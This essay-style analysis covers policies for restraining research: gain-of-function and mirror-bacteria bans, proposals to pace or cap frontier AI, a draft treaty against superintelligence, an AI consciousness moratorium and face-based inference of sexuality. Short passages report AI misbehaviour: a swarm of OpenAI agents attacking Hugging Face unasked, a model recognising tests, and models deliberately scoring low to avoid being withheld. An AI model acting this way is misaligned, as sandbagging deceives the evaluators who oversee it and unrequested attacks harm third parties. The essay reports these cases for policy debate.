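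The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but it took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of requiring a stricter review. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. Doubtful cases can still receive funding if an independent body approves them, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains. Universities must check all their life science research against the definition.

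Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's effective date, which was also roughly the agencies' deadline for issuing detailed guidance. The 40 projects were to stay suspended until then.

The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned for restrictions, welcomed the new policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he approved of judging doubtful cases individually because no list can cover everything biologists might do. Lipsitch, who had also wanted tighter rules, was less happy. He told reporters that the wording left so much uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease.

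Gronvall's claim about the purpose is hard to test, but the penalties make the effect plausible. Under the executive order, a violation by one researcher can count as a violation by the university, which may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life science grants for up to five years. A cautious administrator would rather stop a doubtful project than risk that. The definition in the 2017 policy was also vague, but researchers had little to lose by deciding that it did not apply to them, and hardly anyone came forward. When a definition is vague, the penalty largely determines whether the rule is applied to too few projects or too many.

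None of these rules can ban research that a company or charity pays for, because such a ban would require a law or regulations authorized by one. Trump's order asked for a strategy on privately funded work and, where officials lacked the power to act, a proposal for legislation. Epstein suggests using an existing law on dangerous pathogens, which applies regardless of who funds the research. But he warns that courts might find a definition based on a pathogen's likely properties too unclear to enforce.

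### Mirror bacteria

A footnote to the 2026 policy extends the ban to mirror organisms, which nobody has ever made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things almost always use one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body has trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them might last longer. A mirror bacterium could in principle produce such drugs in large quantities. Some biologists also hoped that building a mirror bacterium would teach them about the origin of life.

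In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to recognise mirror-image ones. Epstein summarises the fear as lethal infections spreading widely among people, animals and plants. The article's lead author, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that goal after studying the risks.

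"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommended that scientists not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It did not recommend that chemists stop making mirror molecules for drugs, and it called for more research on the risks.

Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether a ban is justified at this stage. One difficulty is the lack of evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby could count laboratory infections, but there have been no accidents with mirror bacteria to count. A mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. The authors replied that it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. It is hard to find out how well a mirror bacterium would grow in an animal without making the bacterium, and the ferret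 experiments raised the same difficulty.

Deciding where to stop is also hard. A living mirror cell is easy to define, and a ban on making one would still allow nearly all current chemistry. But many steps lie between a single molecule and a living cell, and some would be useful for making drugs. If chemists complete them all, making the cell may become easy enough for someone to ignore the ban and do it. If governments forbid the steps as well, they will lose some of the drugs that the ban was meant to allow.

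Governments have done little about either mirror bacteria or the steps toward making them. The 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting produced an appeal on mirror life, but the participants had no power to enforce it. The American funding ban of 2026 closed a gap in the 2024 policy, which covered modified and extinct pathogens but not a new organism built from scratch. Epstein had pointed out this gap and proposed adding the word "novel". As of September 2026, according to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against the research, so a private donor in the United States could still pay for it.

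### Restraint before and after the work begins

The No Blue Sky principle gives a good reason to treat the two cases differently. H5N1 already exists and could mutate naturally, so studying how it might become more transmissible might help protect people. Mirror bacteria are not expected to arise naturally, so creating one could protect people only by helping them prepare for someone else doing so. A complete ban is therefore easier to justify for mirror bacteria than for flu, where reviewing each project makes more sense. The 2026 policy bans funding for both kinds of research.

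The timing also made restraint easier with mirror bacteria. By 2012 the flu researchers had laboratories, staff and reputations that depended on the experiments, and they argued that the work was safe. Fouchier disclosed in his reply that public grants supported his research and that he had a flu-related patent. These interests are a reason to have someone else check his numbers, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Few people had comparable interests in mirror bacteria in 2024, and some scientists who might have gained from making them helped write the warning.

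Sinsheimer's warning about uranium enrichment came too late, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria may have done so early enough. Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, their warning counts against Baltimore's claim that nobody can define which research would have to stop, because someone would have to build a mirror bacterium deliberately, probably over many years.

The drawback of acting early is that a ban must rest on predictions. If mirror bacteria would be harmless, a strict ban could keep anyone from finding out. The scientists who warned against making them left room for new evidence to change their minds, but most of it will have to come from experiments that stop short of creating the organism. Their restraint is also untested, since it has been easy to give up something that nobody can yet do. Flu researchers were already able to do the experiments they gave up, and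 their pause lasted a year.

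## Proposals to slow AI development as a whole

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They wanted restraint in work they were already doing and selling, unlike the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria. Baltimore thought society could set the pace of science if it did not choose its directions, and a general slowdown seems to fit that rule, but he was writing about biologists who depended on public grants.

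### Whether the old bargain covers frontier AI

The postwar bargain depended on public money, but investors and customers pay for most research on frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold its shares to the public in November 2026, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* had reported beforehand that the sale could be the biggest ever. A legislature can slow biology by cutting the biology budget, but it has no comparable budget for frontier AI, so it would have to restrict what companies may do or buy.

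AI companies also hide their most valuable results from rivals, whereas the scientists in Polanyi's account co-ordinate by reading one another's results. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, concedes that outsiders struggle to tell how fast the field is moving because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. The work is also close to its applications, since a company can sell a model soon after training it or use it to help build the next one.

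Some of this research still looks like basic science. *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay on AI's likely effects, distinguishes between AI methods, their applications and the adoption of those applications, which happen at different speeds. People who work on methods often have no particular application in mind, since the same model may later be used to write software or summarise medical records. Others, in a field called interpretability, mainly want to understand what happens inside a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

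These arguments apply to only part of AI development. Research into why neural networks learn is basic science, whoever funds it, but a company that trains a model to sell it has an application in mind, even if a very broad one. Polanyi expressly excluded industrial laboratories from his theory.

Whether AI development counts as basic science or technology matters less for a slowdown than it seems to. Baltimore allowed society to set the pace of basic science, and he thought it could restrain technology even more freely. His formula doesn't cover who should set the pace when the public isn't paying.

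### From a pause to a speed limit

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company stopped training such systems in response.

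Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment, which is whether a system does what its makers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection to alignment experiments on those models, but governments could have used the time to set up the testing and auditing he now wants, which did not depend on having better models.

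The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was more cautious. Its signers asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause. They explained that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

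Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This also makes it harder for one company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. But if AI could do all of a rival's research, the rival might get several months' work done in that month, as Rodriguez (2026) explains on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The AI companies could lose the whole market, whereas the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a competitor.

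Amodei went further in September. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
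2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also backed Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could choose not to release what they developed. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which the agents carried out while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

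Researchers including Pachocki, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed, in a personal capacity, a paper on automating AI research. They wanted governments to supervise the research itself. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports that their proposals include limits on how fast capabilities may grow, the power to interrupt high-stakes experiments, and international agreements on pace that each side could verify. They estimated that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop frontier models. They also accepted that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns might prevent such explosive progress.

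On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned his plan into an outline for a law. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes people can build AI safely. The most novel part of the outline would make a company that has trained a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself and has delayed training its next model from November to January.

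How much the waiting period slows a company depends on how often it finishes a model. If a company finishes one every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves it only 30 days to use each model to help develop the next, while a 14-day wait leaves it 106. The company could still use its older models during the wait.

### Who would set the pace

Each of these proposals has supporters who run the companies it would slow. The political scientist Dave Karpf objected to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has since come close to this view. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that breaks its promises could endanger everyone, and he wants a public agency to be able to block the training,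 internal use or release of a model.

So far the agreements are mostly voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, encourages steps similar to the first one Amodei proposed. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

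Congress had written none of Amodei's five principles into law by early December 2026. Parekh (2026) notes that Democrats will control both houses from January, which may improve the chances of a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that two progressive lawmakers think a slowdown doesn't go far enough and have a bill to ban AI that people can't control.

Writing such a law would be easier than making companies follow its spirit. California already has a frontier AI law, SB 53. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for the state and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. The same critic says that the companies, to protect trade secrets, have not given their embedded evaluators everything an employee can see. If so, the secrecy that sets this research apart from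 the science Polanyi described has hindered even the first and easiest of the three steps.

### Ways of measuring pace

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure it. The simplest measure is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Training takes place in large data centres full of specialised chips, so inspectors could monitor it. But Rodriguez compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which stops working once engineers build a more efficient engine. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power to train it.

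A second way is to combine scores from many tests, or benchmarks, into one index. The index measures what models can do, regardless of how their developers achieved it, but only on tasks that can be scored.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In late 2025, METR estimated this length at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. A task length is easier to picture than an index score, but The Decoder warned that the estimate rested on very few tasks.

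The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to what the July signers feared. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only general supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors would make companies report this share. But it could mislead. The share would rise without research getting faster if a company set its models to run thousands of trivial experiments, and it would stay low while research sped up if people kept approving every step out of habit.

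### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi, quotes the main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

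METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it was very unsure of that figure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. People mostly used the models as assistants, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because it came partly from informal polls and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if writing code takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only doubles the project's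 speed.

Other ways of measuring the effect are also unsatisfactory. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR inferred from an eightfold rise in the amount of code at Anthropic that AI had at least doubled each researcher's output (Kwa 2026). He had to assume that the new code was as good as the old, and some colleagues disagreed with him. A randomised trial would be better evidence, but METR reported in February that its trials with software developers had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part (METR 2026).

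The public can't check most of the November study. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is plausible and resembles the case for withholding details of the ferret experiments. Still, readers have to trust METR, which accepts no payment for its work but receives access to models from the companies it evaluates. In METR's favour, it said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI research.

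METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, objected in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that although METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, companies also use chips to run finished models, and that use has grown enormously since 2024.

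This objection is consistent with METR's finding, since AI assistance may have sped up the research while money for chips paid for that assistance. The objection matters for policy because a limit on training compute alone would not prevent the use of other chips to speed up research.

### What a cap would do

If an index of AI capability rises by 14 points a year and governments cap the rise at 7, a gain of 28 points takes four years instead of two. Amodei hopes for a delay of about this length, because he thinks even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If companies would otherwise have doubled their speed, the same gain would have taken one year, and the cap would add three. The faster companies could advance without a fixed cap, the more it delays them and the more profitable it is to break.

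Governments would also have to decide what the cap applies to. Suppose the leading company is at 170 points and a rival is at 156, and each could gain 14 points a year without the cap.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, under either rule | 170 | 177 | 184 |
| Rival, if each company may gain 7 points a year | 156 | 163 | 170 |
| Rival, if only the highest permitted score rises by 7 a year | 156 | 170 | 184 |

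Under the first rule, the rival can never catch up. This would support startup founder Brivael Le Pogam's argument that incumbents would write the rules and then keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him in a hostile roundup of reactions to Amodei. The second rule lets rivals catch up, but it removes much of the leader's reward for being ahead, so the leader has more reason to oppose it.

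Neither rule limits danger directly, because the index doesn't measure danger. If the index is a simple average of ten tests, a model that gains 70 points on the hacking test and nothing on the rest raises it by only 7, which the cap allows. A model that gains 10 points on every test, including translation and arithmetic, exceeds the cap, though it may be much less dangerous. OpenAI had a similar case in the summer of 2026, when it was surprised to find that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company paused its largest training run for several weeks to improve its security.

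Danger also depends on how well a company guards a model, who can use it, and whether it does what its makers intend, and two models with the same score can differ in all of these. Tests are also becoming less reliable. According to Rodriguez, Astra could recognise a test about half the time, and researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a good score would keep them from being released. Under a cap, the company would benefit from a low score too.

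Amodei avoids some of these problems by tying the limit to safety. Under his proposal, an agency could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds if its safeguards had not improved to match. He gives no values for the thresholds, and the agency would still need convincing evidence that a model was safe. But a company that solved its safety problems quickly could go ahead quickly, which a cap on an index would forbid.

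### Carlsmith and Ball on restraint

In March 2026, before most of these proposals, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a general case for being able to slow AI development in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity may not survive if time runs out and people can't control the resulting AI. Having AI do the safety research would help, but would also take time. He therefore wants countries to prepare ways to slow AI development, so that they can use them if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

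He is more doubtful about how a slowdown would work in practice. Frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control, but they can't easily monitor improvements to algorithms. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, then after two years a hidden cluster of 25 units could do what once took 100. A ban that missed a quarter of the chips would therefore delay that result by only two years.

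Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could do harm. An international body with the power to approve new models might concentrate control of AI in a few hands. Authoritarian countries might gain ground. Progress could build up during a restriction and arrive all at once when it ended, giving society less time to adapt than a steady advance would.

Ball worries that efforts to slow AI development will be too broad. He agrees that humans must stay in control of it, and he supports embedded evaluators, public reports of incidents and audits. But he thinks fear of recursive self-improvement could lead governments to treat any use of AI in AI research as dangerous. In his view, only a system that designs its successor without people would be new. He compares this to the climate movement, which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to distrusting energy use and growth in general. A model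 that is better at biology might help someone make a weapon, but it could also lead to new medicines, and companies already rely on capable AI to monitor their other systems.

People would lose real benefits if AI development slowed. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a cure were delayed by two years, some patients would die before it arrived. The loss would be smaller than Ball suggests if companies kept selling their existing models, which Rodriguez argues people are nowhere near using fully. But treatments that only a more capable model could find would still come later.

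*AI as Normal Technology* supports Ball with a different argument. It argues that AI will take decades to transform society because people adopt new tools slowly, and that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if the technology turns out to be ordinary. If change is that slow, society already has much of the time that a slowdown would provide. But the Hugging Face attack is a reason for doubt, because a developer's own agents can do damage before anyone adopts them.

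Ball and Carlsmith disagree more about when to slow AI development than about whether countries should have the means to do so. Ball sees almost no evidence that AI is developing its successors on its own, and METR's study mostly supports his view of the present. Carlsmith argues that countries need to build a way to slow AI development before that evidence appears, since negotiating and verifying an agreement could take longer than the research it is meant to slow. His argument is a good reason to accept the July signers' request, which would sacrifice few benefits, but a weaker reason to cap progress now.

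### Whether a slowdown leaves direction alone

For AI, the nearest equivalent to Baltimore's overall cut in resources is a limit on compute. Because some methods need far more compute than others, a limit would slow some more than others. The uniform budget cut that closed the field with one expensive instrument had the same defect.

Suppose one team wants to train a giant model with 100 units of compute, while another is looking for better algorithms in experiments that use 5 units each. A government limit of 50 units per model would stop the first team without affecting the second. Some members of the first team would probably switch to research on algorithms, the part of AI that Carlsmith says is hardest to monitor. The government would then have encouraged that research without intending to favor any line of work. A limit on a company's total compute would spread the burden more evenly,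 but it would also slow safety research that depends on running large models.

Amodei's plan deliberately favors safety work by exempting it from the waiting period. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 others to follow. This is differential technology development, which is closer to Sinsheimer's position than to Baltimore's.

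Safety research is hard to tell apart from other AI research. Ball points out that research on interpretability and alignment can also make models more capable. A team that learns why a model makes mistakes can use that knowledge to build a safer model or a more powerful one. Somebody therefore has to decide which projects count as safety work, and under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule, the company decides for itself.

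## Proposals to forbid particular lines of AI research

A limit on computing power pushes researchers towards work that needs less of it, such as the search for better algorithms. Some people who want to slow AI would therefore also forbid certain lines of research, even if they use few chips. Others propose bans for reasons largely unrelated to the speed of AI, because they fear that machines might suffer or that software might expose what people keep private. Baltimore doubted that anybody could devise substantive restrictions like these without damaging much more research than intended.

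### AI that develops its own successor

The signers of the July 2026 letter worried most about recursive self-improvement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, adds that people might even ask each new system to refine what counts as "better". After a few generations, the result could be very different from the system they started with.

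AI companies already use AI in their research, so a ban has to specify which use it forbids. In Hyperdimensional, Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making better versions of itself. For example, Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, even among people, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them. He wants laws worldwide to keep people in control, but he opposes a ban on weak recursion.

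The line Ball draws depends on who makes the decisions. When METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster on well-specified tasks, he asked who had specified them, and suspected that people had. The question is sensible, but the answer can change gradually. Managers might at first choose every experiment, later only the goal for each month, and eventually just approve whatever the AI proposes. A manager with 480 proposals to approve in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. The company could truthfully report that a person had authorised every step, even though nobody was in control in Ball's sense.

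A law could reduce this problem by naming decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting a large training run or changing a model's goals. Evaluators working inside an AI company could check how often people rejected or altered the AI's proposals, but only if the company let them in.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes a blunter rule that would prevent anyone from building an AI able to do the research. For example, the rule might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could judge whether a manager is really in charge. But the rule could deprive programmers of the coding assistants they now rely on, and Scher concedes that evaluators can't yet establish the full extent of a model's abilities.

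Under Ball's narrower ban, companies would lose only the time they could save by removing people from the process altogether. The strongest objection is that the ban would leave much of the danger in place. Ball expects that weak recursion could make AI more capable very quickly over the coming year or so, and riskier in fields such as biology and chemistry. A company could cause a disaster that way even with people in charge throughout. Ball would rely on audits, disclosure and better security to address those risks.

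Zittrain gives a reason to write the ban early. He thinks there might be ways to reverse course after AI begins to improve itself, but people might not want to use them, because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that some people would consider immoral to refuse.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a much wider ban. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. To prevent this, members of its Technical Governance Team have drafted a treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people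 at every mental task. The halt could last for decades.

The treaty would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². Training R1, the model DeepSeek released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

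These limits would not hold for long if research continued. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving on its own. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

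- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or greatly reduce the computing it needs
- ways of training AI on scattered computers, or of getting round the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and could update the definitions as the field changed. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal unless it advanced general abilities towards superintelligence.

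That exemption would be hard to apply. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. An official who read their plan beforehand would have seen research on a particular application and probably allowed it. The draft requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing such inadvertent discoveries, so the Google team would have had to report their result and keep it secret. Baltimore's point about unplanned discoveries applies here, because nobody could have prevented this one by forbidding research in the obvious area.

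Detecting forbidden research would be harder still. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. The treaty would let anyone own 16 without supervision, so inspectors would have to monitor people rather than chips to find such research. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher's list of 28 possible methods also includes lie detectors, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers.

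Scher gives two reasons why a ban might work anyway. First, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Second, most people would obey the law. His estimate, which he calls speculative, is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years would become about forty at 10 per cent. But the estimate depends on the law deterring the people who do the research. Once AI can do the research, a secret data centre needs only chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

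The draft cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions, but this is weak support because biologists could recognise the forbidden experiments by their materials, and most of the rules soon loosened. A closer precedent in the draft is the American "born secret" doctrine, which dates from 1946 and makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question, since an algorithm may be no more than a page of mathematics.

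The treaty would deprive people of more efficient chips and the benefits of better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues accept this and agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it. Whether the ban is justified depends on how much it would reduce that chance and what harm it might do. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but think an unrestrained AI race would concentrate power more.

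Someone would also have to decide when research could resume. Carlsmith expects an international body could hardly approve further steps unless the participating countries shared their algorithms. Approving new models safely might therefore spread the knowledge the treaty was meant to restrict.

### Artificial consciousness

Other researchers want restraint for the machine's own sake. Metzinger (2021), a philosopher at the University of Mainz, called in *Artificial Suffering* for a global ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" consciousness in machines. He fears that conscious machines would suffer and might one day far outnumber people. Evolution has already produced an explosion of suffering in animals, and he thinks it unethical to risk a second one while nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering. The ban could end early or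 continue after 2050, depending on what researchers learn.

He proposes four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

1. it has conscious experiences
2. it has a conscious model of itself, so that an experience feels like its own
3. some of its experiences are ones it wants to end
4. it can't see these experiences as mere representations, so it can't distance itself from them.

If he is right, engineers can prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four. He treats the second as a red line and says nobody should deliberately create even a rudimentary artificial self.

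A funder could enforce the first half of the ban by reading research proposals, though researchers might rename their work, as many did after the 2003 list. The words "knowingly risks" are a bigger problem because experts disagree about the risk. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, report that the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25 per cent or more, and that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks only living things can be conscious. A company that agreed with Chalmers would knowingly run the risk whenever it trained a more advanced model, while one that agreed with Seth would not. The ban could therefore cover most frontier AI or almost none of it, and it would give developers a reason to avoid learning whether their models might be conscious.

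Better science might settle the matter, but it doesn't seem close to doing so. Hoel (2026) reports in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* that a recent attempt to estimate the probability by combining many theories gave results from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

A strict ban could also stop some of the research that would reduce this uncertainty. Metzinger wants more study of suffering, but he admits that such study may create the first machine that suffers. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) similarly notes that researchers may have to run a harmful test before they learn that the system deserved protection from it. It also points out that consciousness might emerge by accident as AI becomes more capable, and that companies won't give up profitable research on their own.

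*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) makes the more basic objection that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. If this means that machines are not the kind of thing that can suffer, the objection assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Metzinger's argument requires only a real possibility that machines can suffer.

The best reply to Metzinger is a less ambitious proposal by Butlin and Lappas, who suggest five principles for organisations to adopt voluntarily and publicly. The principles cover the aims and methods of research, the sharing of knowledge and what organisations tell the public. They are also meant for companies with no interest in consciousness, because those that train the most capable models are the most likely to create a conscious system by accident. A company could follow the principles without first deciding whether Chalmers or Seth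 is right. They would not bind a company that refused to adopt them, but Butlin and Lappas note that investors and other funders could make adoption a condition of support.

### Private traits from faces

While research on artificial consciousness might harm the thing that researchers build, research on reading faces can harm people who have nothing to do with the laboratory. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study of whether software could tell gay people from straight people by their photographs. A psychology journal published it in 2018. They took the pictures from an American dating site where users had said which sex they were looking for. An existing face-recognition program turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers went with which group. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight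 man, the model picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time. It was right 71 per cent of the time for women. Human judges were right 61 per cent of the time for men and 54 per cent for women.

Gay rights groups called the study both dangerous and junk science. Wang and Kosinski replied that they had used only widely available tools and that they wanted to warn people about what governments and companies could already do.

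The study could be both unsound and dangerous. Researchers from Google and Princeton argued that the model might have relied on glasses, make-up, beards and camera angles instead of the shape of the face. That would undermine any conclusion about biology, but software that recognises grooming could still expose people. Inaccurate software can also do harm. Suppose the police in a country that punishes homosexuality use a tool that correctly classifies 80 per cent of gay men and 80 per cent of straight men on a group of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay. It flags 40 gay men, who are now in danger because they were correctly identified, and 190 straight men, who make up more than four in five of the suspects. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) describes the false arrest of an American, Robert Williams, after a face-recognition error.

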